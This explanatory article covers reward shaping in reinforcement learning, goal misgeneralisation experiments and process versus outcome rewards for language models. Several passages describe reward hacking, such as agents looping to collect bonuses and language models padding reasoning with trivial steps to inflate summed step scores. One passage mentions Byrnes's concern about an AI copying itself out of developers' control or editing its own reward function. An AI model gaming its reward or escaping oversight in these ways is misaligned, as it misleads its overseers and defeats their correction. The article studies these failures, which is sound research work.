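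The simplest case is a bonus too small to make any loop profitable. In Klassen's row of states, a bonus of b for each forward move makes a forward-and-back pair worth b − 2, so the direct route remains best for any bonus below 2. With a bonus of 1.5, a forward move yields 0.5 and a backward move yields −1, so the agent still learns the direction from its first few moves. The designer has to know the step penalty to choose such a bonus. Without a step penalty or discounting, any bonus for forward moves alone would create a profitable loop.

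A bonus that the agent can collect only once is also fairly safe. If the soccer robot were rewarded only for its first touch in each game, it would gain nothing by vibrating. The bonus could still change its choice between two plans, but only if their task returns differed by less than the bonus. The robot's state would have to include whether it had already touched the ball.

The harm a proxy reward does also depends on how often the agent can reach the real goal. In the three-state example, a proxy reward of 5 in the middle state was disastrous when the agent had to wait an average of 100 steps in the common state. If the average wait is under 19 steps, the same proxy does no harm, because the agent reaches the goal often enough that moving on is worth more than 5 per step. A bonus for an intermediate step is therefore most dangerous in tasks where reward is rare, which are also the tasks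 where designers are most tempted to add one.

Another way to use a bonus that would be unsafe if permanent is to remove it before training ends, as Knox and colleagues recommend. To answer the objection that a realistic crash penalty would teach a beginner never to move, they suggest setting the true penalty first, starting training with a lower one, and raising it to its true level as the car improves. Once the temporary reward is gone, the optimal policies are those of the true task, but the agent still needs enough training to change any habits it has picked up. It can also lose useful habits, as shown in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where scores fell when a novelty bonus faded out.

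Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in designing a shaping reward if it is kept separate from the task reward, because shaping is then part of the method for solving the task and the task stays fixed. They advise writing the task reward first and reporting the return both with and without shaping. This reveals when an agent can collect a bonus repeatedly in a loop, because the shaped return keeps rising while the return under the task reward stalls or falls.

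## What shaping does to learning in experiments

Designers add shaping rewards to make agents learn faster, but the invariance theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Evidence for it has to come from experiments, beginning with two grid worlds in the 1999 paper that proved the theorem.

### The 1999 grid worlds

Klassen describes the first environment as a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent that heads for the goal gets roughly 0.8 squares closer per step. From d squares away it needs about d/0.8 steps, and Ng, Harada and Russell used −d/0.8 as the potential. In a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. They compared shaping with this potential,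 shaping with half of it, and no shaping.

In the other grid, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential depends on n, the number of these five subgoals that the agent has reached:

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. If t is the same everywhere, each flag raises the potential by 0.2t and all other steps leave it unchanged. The experiment also included a more finely tuned version.

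Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice. The conditions were favourable, though, because the designers knew where the goal was and how often the agent slipped, so they could write a potential close to the optimal value function.

### A humanoid that learns to run

Later studies of grid worlds and pole balancing also found large gains in learning speed, but few researchers had tried potentials on anything as complicated as a humanoid robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, tested them on one in simulation. The robot's policy controls ten leg joints and learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. The task reward combines a bonus for matching a commanded speed and turning rate with penalties for high torque, jerky movement and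 tipping over.

The researchers added three shaping terms, one each for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. In one version, the robot received these terms as plain bonuses at every step. In another, they served as potentials, so the robot received only the change in each. A third version had no shaping. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared the versions by task reward alone.

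Agents trained with potentials, with plain bonuses and without shaping all reached similar performance within 1,000 policy updates. Potentials gave a marginally higher return slightly sooner. They also made the results more consistent, with a variance across the ten runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for plain bonuses and 2.025 without shaping.

A larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues used one shaping term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potentials were far less sensitive to the weight than plain bonuses were. With plain bonuses at high weights, the robot kept to the rewarded posture and did worse at the task. The bonus for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

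The robot earns up to 10 per step for matching the commanded speed and, at the tuned weight, up to 5 per step for staying upright. Multiplying that weight by ten raises the maximum posture reward to 50 per step, five times the maximum for speed. With potential-based shaping, the robot gains almost nothing by holding a posture.

The agent does gain a little, because the researchers left the discount out of the shaping reward after finding that including it made training unstable. The agent still discounted its return by 0.99, so shaping was no longer guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The mismatch adds a bonus of 0.01Φ(s') per step. For the upright torso, this is at most 0.01, or 0.1 at ten times the weight, compared with 5 for the plain bonus.

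### Tuning many terms

This tolerance matters because robot designers usually have many terms to tune. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes manual shaping as an engineer defining each reward term and tuning each weight, and mentions potentials as a way to make this easier. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), a two-legged robot learned to walk, run and jump with a reward of 72 terms, 24 of which varied across the skills. The paper describes this as relatively streamlined, yet testing every combination of three values for each of those 24 terms would take about 282 billion training runs.

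Designers have to tune the weights of reward terms a few at a time, and a weight can be too small or too large. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) varied one weight at a time in simulations of human arm movement. Too small a weight on the distance to the target could make training fail, too large a penalty for effort tended to lower the success rate, and too large a bonus could slow learning. If a term works over a hundredfold range of weights, the designer's first guess will probably work.

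### Potentials from a vision-language model

If a potential can tolerate bad knowledge as well as a bad scale, the designer could have a model supply the knowledge. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests this with small vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The model receives two pictures of a robot arm and a short description of the goal, and picks the picture that shows more progress. A neural network learns a score from many such choices, and the potential is this score squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9. Terminal states have a potential of 0, so the policy guarantee holds.

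The experiments cover seven tasks, such as opening a window or turning on a light, with five runs per method. In five tasks the model chose correctly 55% to 75% of the time, and agents with the potential learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward. Adding the learned score directly to the reward worked about as well in two of these tasks but interfered with learning a good policy in the other three.

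In the remaining two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model was right only about 48% of the time, no better than always picking the same picture. Agents with these potentials still did slightly better than agents without shaping.

Another test replaced the model with a program that had the right answer but gave the wrong one at a chosen rate. In the door task, with 20 runs per setting, shaping began to clearly improve learning when 60% of the answers were right. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to do worse than unshaped agents at first, but they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong.

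Oddly, these agents also outperformed the unshaped ones. The paper suggests that shaping may have made them explore more efficiently, even though it steered them in the wrong direction. If so, part of the gain in the other tasks may also come from better exploration rather than the model's knowledge.

### Progress potentials for language agents

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that are themselves language models. The agents do household tasks and school science experiments in simulators. For each task, a pretrained model turns one successful demonstration into ordered milestones with values from 0 to 1. In one example, finding a cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, the same model judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential.

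The researchers deliberately gave up the policy guarantee. Their shaping reward uses a discount of 0.99, but the agent's return uses 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The difference leaves a bonus of 0.0495Φ(s') on each intermediate step, which rewards the agent for making progress early and keeping it.

With these numbers, such a bonus can make stalling at a high milestone worthwhile only when trying to finish is risky. The potentials always add less than 1 to an episode's return, while finishing the task gives a reward of 10. Even if the agent finishes on the 30th and last step, that reward is worth about 1.7 when discounted to the first step.

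The baseline used the same agents but rewarded only the final outcome. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Household, outcome only | Household, with potentials | Science, outcome only | Science, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

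Success rates rose in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The potentials may not account for all of the gain, because the new method also scores each action separately, while the baseline gives every action in an attempt the same score.

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues' judge picked the right milestone 87% of the time in the household tasks and 70% in the science tasks. Despite these errors, the average gain was 5.1 points in both. However, they did not train agents on deliberately wrong potentials.

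### Reward code written by a language model

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the shaping reward as Python code. The code does not have to be potential-based, so the shaping reward is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The agents used PPO to learn grid puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door to reach a goal.

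In the refined version of the method, the agent first trains for 500 episodes, and simple rules check the result. If the shaped return is high but successes are rare, for example, the rules warn that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task. The language model then revises its code, and the cycle can repeat up to three times before the full training run. These are average success rates over ten runs:

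| Puzzle | No shaping | First code | Refined code | Human-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra training does not explain the gain on DoorKey-8×8. Unshaped agents given the same total number of training episodes as the refined method succeeded only 4.7% of the time.

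The quality of the first code varied widely. When Wang and colleagues retrained agents on one version of the DoorKey code with different random seeds, the success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points across different versions of the code. One version gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, which created a positive reward cycle. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

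It is less clear how much the diagnosis itself helped, because the refined method also started with better instructions. When both methods received the same instructions, refinement changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points across three language models and two puzzles. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The diagnosis can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues tried the method on simulated running tasks that have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always 0. The rules diagnosed reward hacking every time, so the language model removed bonuses that worked.

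### When shaping saves experience

Shaping made DoorKey-8×8 solvable but lowered success in FourRooms, so designers want to know in advance which tasks it will help. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial answer. It measures learning by regret, the total return an agent loses during training by not yet acting optimally. The analysis starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and may have to explore nearly every state.

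In their version, the designer supplies a rough value estimate Ṽ(s) and a factor β of at least 1 such that, in every state,

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

This makes βṼ a ceiling on each state's value. The algorithm caps the agent's value estimates at this ceiling and makes the exploration bonus proportional to Ṽ. If an action would be worse than the best alternative even if the next state were worth its full ceiling, the agent soon stops taking it. The agent also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

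Suppose the optimal value of a state is 0.8, and one action leads, without any reward, to a region where Ṽ is 0.4. If β is 1.5, the upper bound on value in that region is 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the agent can rule the region out after some visits to its edge. If β is 3, the bound is 1.2 and the agent has to explore further.

The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states left after this pruning. Ruling out half the states lowers it by 29%, and ruling out 99% lowers it by 90%. The term also depends less on episode length when the ceiling is low, as it can be in a long task that gives a single reward of 1.

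Results from simulated mazes fit this account. Shaping helped more when the agent started in the middle of a corridor, with the goal on one side and many useless states on the other, than when all exploration led in the same direction. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but a very large β slowed learning.

The proof assumes a table of states, episodes of fixed length, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a ceiling that is never too low. It covers only this way of using the designer's estimate, in which the agent never receives γΦ(s') − Φ(s) as a reward, so it does not guarantee that ordinary potential-based shaping will speed up learning.

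### Speed, robustness and final performance

The evidence that shaping speeds up learning is strongest in tasks with sparse rewards, when the shaping signal guides the agent in roughly the right direction. Results conflict when the task reward is already dense. In *MAPL* (2026), a method that learns rewards for walking robots from preferences, removing the potential-based part substantially slowed training in four tasks. But Wang and colleagues found that on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, unshaped agents reached a return of 882 in 1,600 episodes, while agents with refined reward code reached only 525 when the episodes used to test the code counted toward the same total. Those test episodes would have been more useful as ordinary training.

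The evidence that shaping is robust to scale comes mainly from the humanoid benchmark, and that robustness has limits. *SLOPE* (2026), which learns potentials for agents that also learn a model of their environment, worked best with a shaping weight of 1 and got worse above that. *MAPL* reports that adding potential-based shaping to two competing methods often made training unstable or stopped progress early, and attributes this to poor underlying rewards.

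Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the guarantee also becomes approximate when common training software normalises rewards. The shaping rewards don't cancel exactly if their scale changes during training. In the door-opening test, agents still learned even when the signal was completely reversed. This directly supports robustness to wrong knowledge, but only on a single task.

An agent can fail to learn the optimal policy even when shaping preserves it. In a grid-world experiment in *RECREG* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, automatically generated potentials led one algorithm to a suboptimal policy. Another collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

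On the humanoid, potentials improved the robot's gait, though the task return barely reflected it. Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and its runs often ended early in fast turns. Plain bonuses and potentials both corrected this, even though the potentials barely changed the total reward for any complete run. The plain bonuses also held the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, close to the designer's target of 0.6. With potentials it ran at 0.639 metres, so it learned the better gait without being held to the designer's guess about height.

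## How a critic forms values when rewards are rare

An agent without shaping has to build all its preferences from the task reward. It can do so in the corridor because the critic updates its value estimate for each state using its estimate for the next state, so value can reach states that have never given a reward.

### How one reward spreads backwards

Suppose all the critic's estimates start at 0 and the agent walks straight from s1 to the goal in every episode. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, each step moves V(s) halfway towards r + 0.9V(s'):

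| Episodes completed | V(s1) | V(s2) | V(s3) | V(s4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

In the second episode, the step from s3 to s4 has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, although it earns no reward. Value moves back one state per episode and reaches s1 in the fourth.

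An agent that knows where each step leads can choose by comparing these estimates. After one episode, it prefers to step right from s3, because s4 has a value of 0.5 and s2 has a value of 0. After two episodes, it also prefers to step right from s2, and after three, from s1. The estimates are still far too low then, but the agent needs only their order to choose correctly.

Learning is slow in a larger task if value moves back only one state per episode. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a textbook chapter, describes a maze with 47 states and a reward only at the goal. A Q-learning agent needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. Another agent also remembered where each action had led and replayed 50 remembered steps after every real one. It needed about three episodes with the same reward.

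The TD(λ) method speeds up the process differently, by passing part of each error back to the states the agent visited earlier. With λ at 0.5, the first success in the corridor would give the four states values of 0.046, 0.101, 0.225 and 0.5.

### Game players trained on wins and losses

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an early success of TD(λ) with sparse rewards, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and received no reward until the end of each game. The network estimated the probability of each final outcome from the current position. The program used these estimates to score every legal move and chose the one with the best expected outcome.

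The network started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 in normal human play. But even random play eventually produces a winner, so every game ended with a useful signal, unlike a failed attempt at a maze.

Within a few thousand games, TD-Gammon's network had learned elementary tactics such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, the best network that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Later versions of TD-Gammon also received hand-crafted descriptions of the position, trained for longer and searched a little way ahead. One of them lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Human knowledge of backgammon helped these versions through the network's inputs, but the reward stayed the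 same.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same idea to chess, shogi and Go. It also learned from self-play with a reward only for the final result, and combined its learned value estimates with a search through possible future moves.

### Judging a plan before the reward arrives

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that agents that plan use their learned value function to judge complex plans. The reward function scores a plan only after the agent has carried it out, and can then correct the value function only for next time.

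Suppose the corridor has a door in s2 that gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, but the agent has never tried it. The agent's estimate is still 0 for the door and 0.81 for stepping right. A greedy agent therefore walks past the door every time, even though the door is by far the best option under the reward function. If the agent tried the door once, its estimate for the door would rise to 2.5, and it would choose the door from then on.

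Byrnes gives the example of the many people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but they choose based on their learned values, which rate that plan low. Some people go further and change what they will find rewarding. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

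The example shows that a reward can't influence a choice until the person has experienced it or learned to predict it, but not that the person's values have departed from the reward function. Addiction brings negative rewards later, and a value function includes those too. If a drug gives a reward of 10 at once and −2 at every later step, its return with γ at 0.9 is 10 − 18 = −8, so even a perfectly accurate critic would assign taking it a negative value. Byrnes treats the case as a disagreement between the value function and the reward function, which requires also assuming that the drug would be rewarding on balance.

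Byrnes says that refusing the drug seems sensible to us because we see the choice from the agent's point of view. A programmer who wrote an agent's reward function would see it differently, because it is hard to predict what the agent will try to do if it avoids some of its rewards or edits the reward function to match its current values.

### The brain as a steering part and a learning part

The drug example also assumes that human brains do something like reinforcement learning. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, as an essay in Asterisk magazine explains. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution and supplies rewards and other training signals. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It can do little useful at birth, but gradually learns to model the world, make plans and predict how well they will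 work.

In Byrnes's account, circuits called Thought Assessors learn to predict how the steering part of the brain will react to a thought. One predicts how rewarding the thought is overall, which is roughly what a critic does. The steering part corresponds to the reward function.

On this account, people do not learn from a sparse reward. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach an animal, so evolution, like a designer who adds many bonuses along the way, provides what the essay calls a "scaffold of intermediate rewards" for things such as food, warmth, play and exploration. A person's refusal of a drug is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose values all come from one rare reward.

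The account is a hypothesis, and researchers disagree about its central claim, that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects many computational neuroscientists, such as Randall O'Reilly, to support this claim. He expects it to be opposed by most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who believe evolution built specialised abilities into the mind.

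The *Asterisk* essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". Its evidence includes a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution stored detailed instructions there, but it does not rule out built-in abilities in the cortex.

### Several value functions can fit the same rewards

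It is easier to study how far an agent's values can depart from the reward function in artificial agents. Rewards correct the critic only in situations the agent has experienced. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of a network can perform equally well in training but behave differently in a new situation. Which version training produces depends partly on chance and partly on the network's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others.

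Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, and in training the coin is always beside a wall. A simple critic adds up a contribution from the coin and a contribution from the wall. Training requires only that the two add up to 1, so all of these critics fit perfectly:

| Contribution of coin | Contribution of wall | Value of both together | Value of coin alone | Value of wall alone |
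|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a new level separates the coin from the wall, the first critic favours the coin and the last two favour the wall.

The learning rule determines which of these critics the agent ends up with. Suppose the wall takes up more of the screen, so its input to the critic is 2 and the coin's is 1. Each correction changes a weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at 0, the wall's weight grows twice as fast and its input is twice as large, so its contribution grows four times as fast. Learning stops when the coin contributes 0.2 and the wall contributes 0.8.

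More training of the same kind changes nothing because the error is now 0. If the coin sometimes appears away from the wall, the critic's estimate of its value there is too low, so the error returns. Continued training then moves the critic towards the first row, the only one that fits both kinds of level.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

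Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward function is correct and the agent scores badly on it.

An agent that always runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels. With coins in random places, it got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so the paper suggests the small difference may come from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

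Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a few exceptions are not always enough. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When they placed the cheese randomly within a region around that corner, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

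Agents can also learn to value something that is only a means to a reward, even when no designer has added a bonus for it. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Value had probably spread back from chests to keys and stayed there when keys became plentiful.

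The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn as a goal because it happened more often than opening chests. When the task reward is sparse, an agent may therefore adopt a more frequent event as its goal.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a game where apples gave a reward of 1, collisions with monsters gave −1, and shields protected the agent but gave no reward. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and got fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

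### Later work on predicting and preventing it

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. It considers a mouse that may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. If that share rises to 99% after training, and each mistake lowers the return by 0.5, the same mouse loses 0.495 on average.

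One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, training shifts to levels where the cheese is away from the corner. An agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is provably within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

In experiments, agents trained with current versions of the method misgeneralised less often than agents given standard training, though they sometimes still did. The method needs levels that distinguish the two goals, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The designer influences what the agent learns to value by choosing its experience instead of adding rewards.

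In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how earlier training affects an agent's preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had a single goal, and others had two in succession. The agents then faced mazes containing pairs of objects, including colours and shapes they had never seen.

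Training had not settled these choices, but the agents were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score for each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent comes to value thus varies with the details of the experiment, and the reward function alone is not enough to identify it.

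Values from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even when the second goal did not share the valued feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have.

The simple critic behaves the same way. If the agent first learns that a coin alone is worth 1, adding a wall beside the coin produces no error, so the wall gets no value. If the coin and wall appear together from the start and have equal inputs, each contributes 0.5.

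This suggests a risk in removing a shaping bonus late in training, although Brown and Young did not test shaping. Even if the final reward is correct, values learned from the bonus could persist in situations that later training doesn't cover.

### When experience corrects the values

The argument that learned values differ from the reward function holds only when the agent's experience is limited. A Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table converges to the optimal values if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. In the corridor with the untried door, even occasional random actions would eventually reveal the reward of 5.

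A table also has separate entries for a coin beside a wall and a coin on its own, so an agent that uses a table would have no learned values to guide it in a new level and would not consistently run to the wall. Goal misgeneralisation therefore occurs only in agents that generalise and have not explored everything, which includes almost any agent in a large environment.

An agent that keeps learning after training can correct its values, provided its mistakes are reversible. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a world where chopping trees gave a reward and trees grew back more slowly as their number fell. The agent first learned to chop well and cut down all the trees in most copies of the world. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent could not recover.

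Byrnes has the same concern about an AI system that plans to copy itself out of its developers' control or edit its own reward function, because a correction after the plan has succeeded is too late.

### Agents that act without consulting a critic

Byrnes's claim applies to agents that use value estimates to choose actions, as TD-Gammon did for every move. In REINFORCE, which has no critic, the effective values are in the policy. The same was true of the CoinRun agent, whose critic only helped to train its actor.

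Langosco and colleagues examined what the agent's critic had learned by comparing the values it gave to 950 images from the game. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Further tests suggested that the critic was responding largely to the end wall.

The researchers then let the agent pass through that wall, and it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An agent guided by the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, because the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

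## Process and outcome rewards in training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a modern version of the shaping problem. They can reward the model only when its final answer is correct (an outcome reward), or they can also score the steps that led to the answer (process rewards). For a maths problem, an outcome reward might be 1 for the right number and 0 for anything else, regardless of the reasoning that came before it.

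### States, actions and critics in text

The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action can be the next token (a word or part of a word), a line of reasoning or, for agents that use tools, a whole turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats each turn as an action and defines the state as the history of the task prompt, the model's outputs and the environment's replies. A single reward arrives when the interaction ends. If the model only writes text, the result of each action is certain because the new piece is added to the existing text. If the agent also receives web pages or search results, the next state depends partly on chance.

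Some training methods have a critic. PPO, for example, trains a second network to estimate the value at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If a wrong answer has nine sound steps and one mistake, the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58, so the model has to learn from many such answers which step was wrong.

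Process rewards could identify the mistake directly, but someone has to produce them. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes two common sources. People can mark each step as right or wrong, which is laborious, or a program can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it succeeds. Developers then train a process reward model to predict these labels for new steps.

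A success rate is an estimate of value, so a process reward model trained on success rates resembles a critic. But using its estimates as rewards at every step, instead of only to correct the policy, treats a means to success as an end in itself.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step scores

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The laboratory trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO and simple rules that checked the final answer and the output's format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

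DeepSeek tried process reward models but left them out for three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still found these models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search.

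The outcome reward was also less sparse than it looks. If every problem were equally hard, a model that is right 15.6% of the time would produce at least one correct answer in 93% of groups of 16. An agent that starts out acting at random in a long maze would rarely reach the reward. On problems that the model never solves, though, every answer in the group gets 0, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

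DeepSeek's result therefore shows that step scores are unnecessary when a capable model faces problems it can sometimes solve and a program can check the answers. The result is weaker evidence about long tasks with few successes, where developers have continued to try step scores. *RSPO* (2026), a paper on agents that work over many turns, lists five recent methods for building process rewards. One of them, PRIME, keeps updating its scorer during training, which addresses DeepSeek's third objection but requires the extra work. *RSPO* warns that process rewards can speed up training but may conflict with the outcome reward.

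### What happens when step scores are added up

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of future rewards, so a model scored on each step can increase its total reward by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they trained models on maths problems with learned rewards added to the reward for success. Some models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps, and learned rewards could leave them worse at maths than training on success alone.

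Suppose a scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the model's reward is the sum of these scores plus 1 for a right final answer. A correct five-step solution with a score of 0.9 per step earns 5.5. If the model adds twenty trivial restatements that score 1 each, it earns another 20, so a padded wrong answer can earn far more than a short correct one.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes that limit the total reward. One caps the score of each step. The other rewards each step with the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so that most of the terms cancel when added up, much as they do in potential-based shaping. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum with a minimum, defining the value of a step as the lowest score from that step onward. Adding restatements that score 1 to the five-step solution then leaves its value at 0.9.

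In these experiments, training on the usual sum of step scores collapsed almost at once. Training on the minimum score matched the performance of training on verified answers in about 30% of the training steps. The best model also received verified answers for a tenth of its problems, which further reduced reward hacking. These results support DeepSeek's concern about hacking, but much of the problem came from how training combined the scores.

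### Paying for a change in the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure this chance for a separate model, the prover, which takes over after the step and tries to finish the solution.

Call the prover μ, and let V^μ(s) be its chance of success from the partial solution s. Adding step a turns s into s', so Q^μ(s, a) = V^μ(s'). The reward for progress is the prover's advantage:

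A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s) = V^μ(s') − V^μ(s)

This reward has the potential-based form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with Φ = V^μ and γ = 1. A restatement that leaves the prover's chances of success unchanged gets zero reward, and a mistake that lowers them immediately gets a negative reward.

The reward departs from potential-based shaping at the end of the solution, where the potential should be 0. The prover's chance of success there is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is the outcome reward R. The progress rewards for a whole solution therefore add up to R − V^μ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. With a weight of α on progress, the total return is

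R + α[R − V^μ(s₀)] = (1 + α)R − αV^μ(s₀)

This departure is harmless, because it multiplies the outcome reward by a positive number and subtracts a constant for each prompt.

The way the method assigns credit matters more. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit a step with its own progress reward and all the later ones. Setlur and colleagues credit it with only its own, so they train the current policy π on

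Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)
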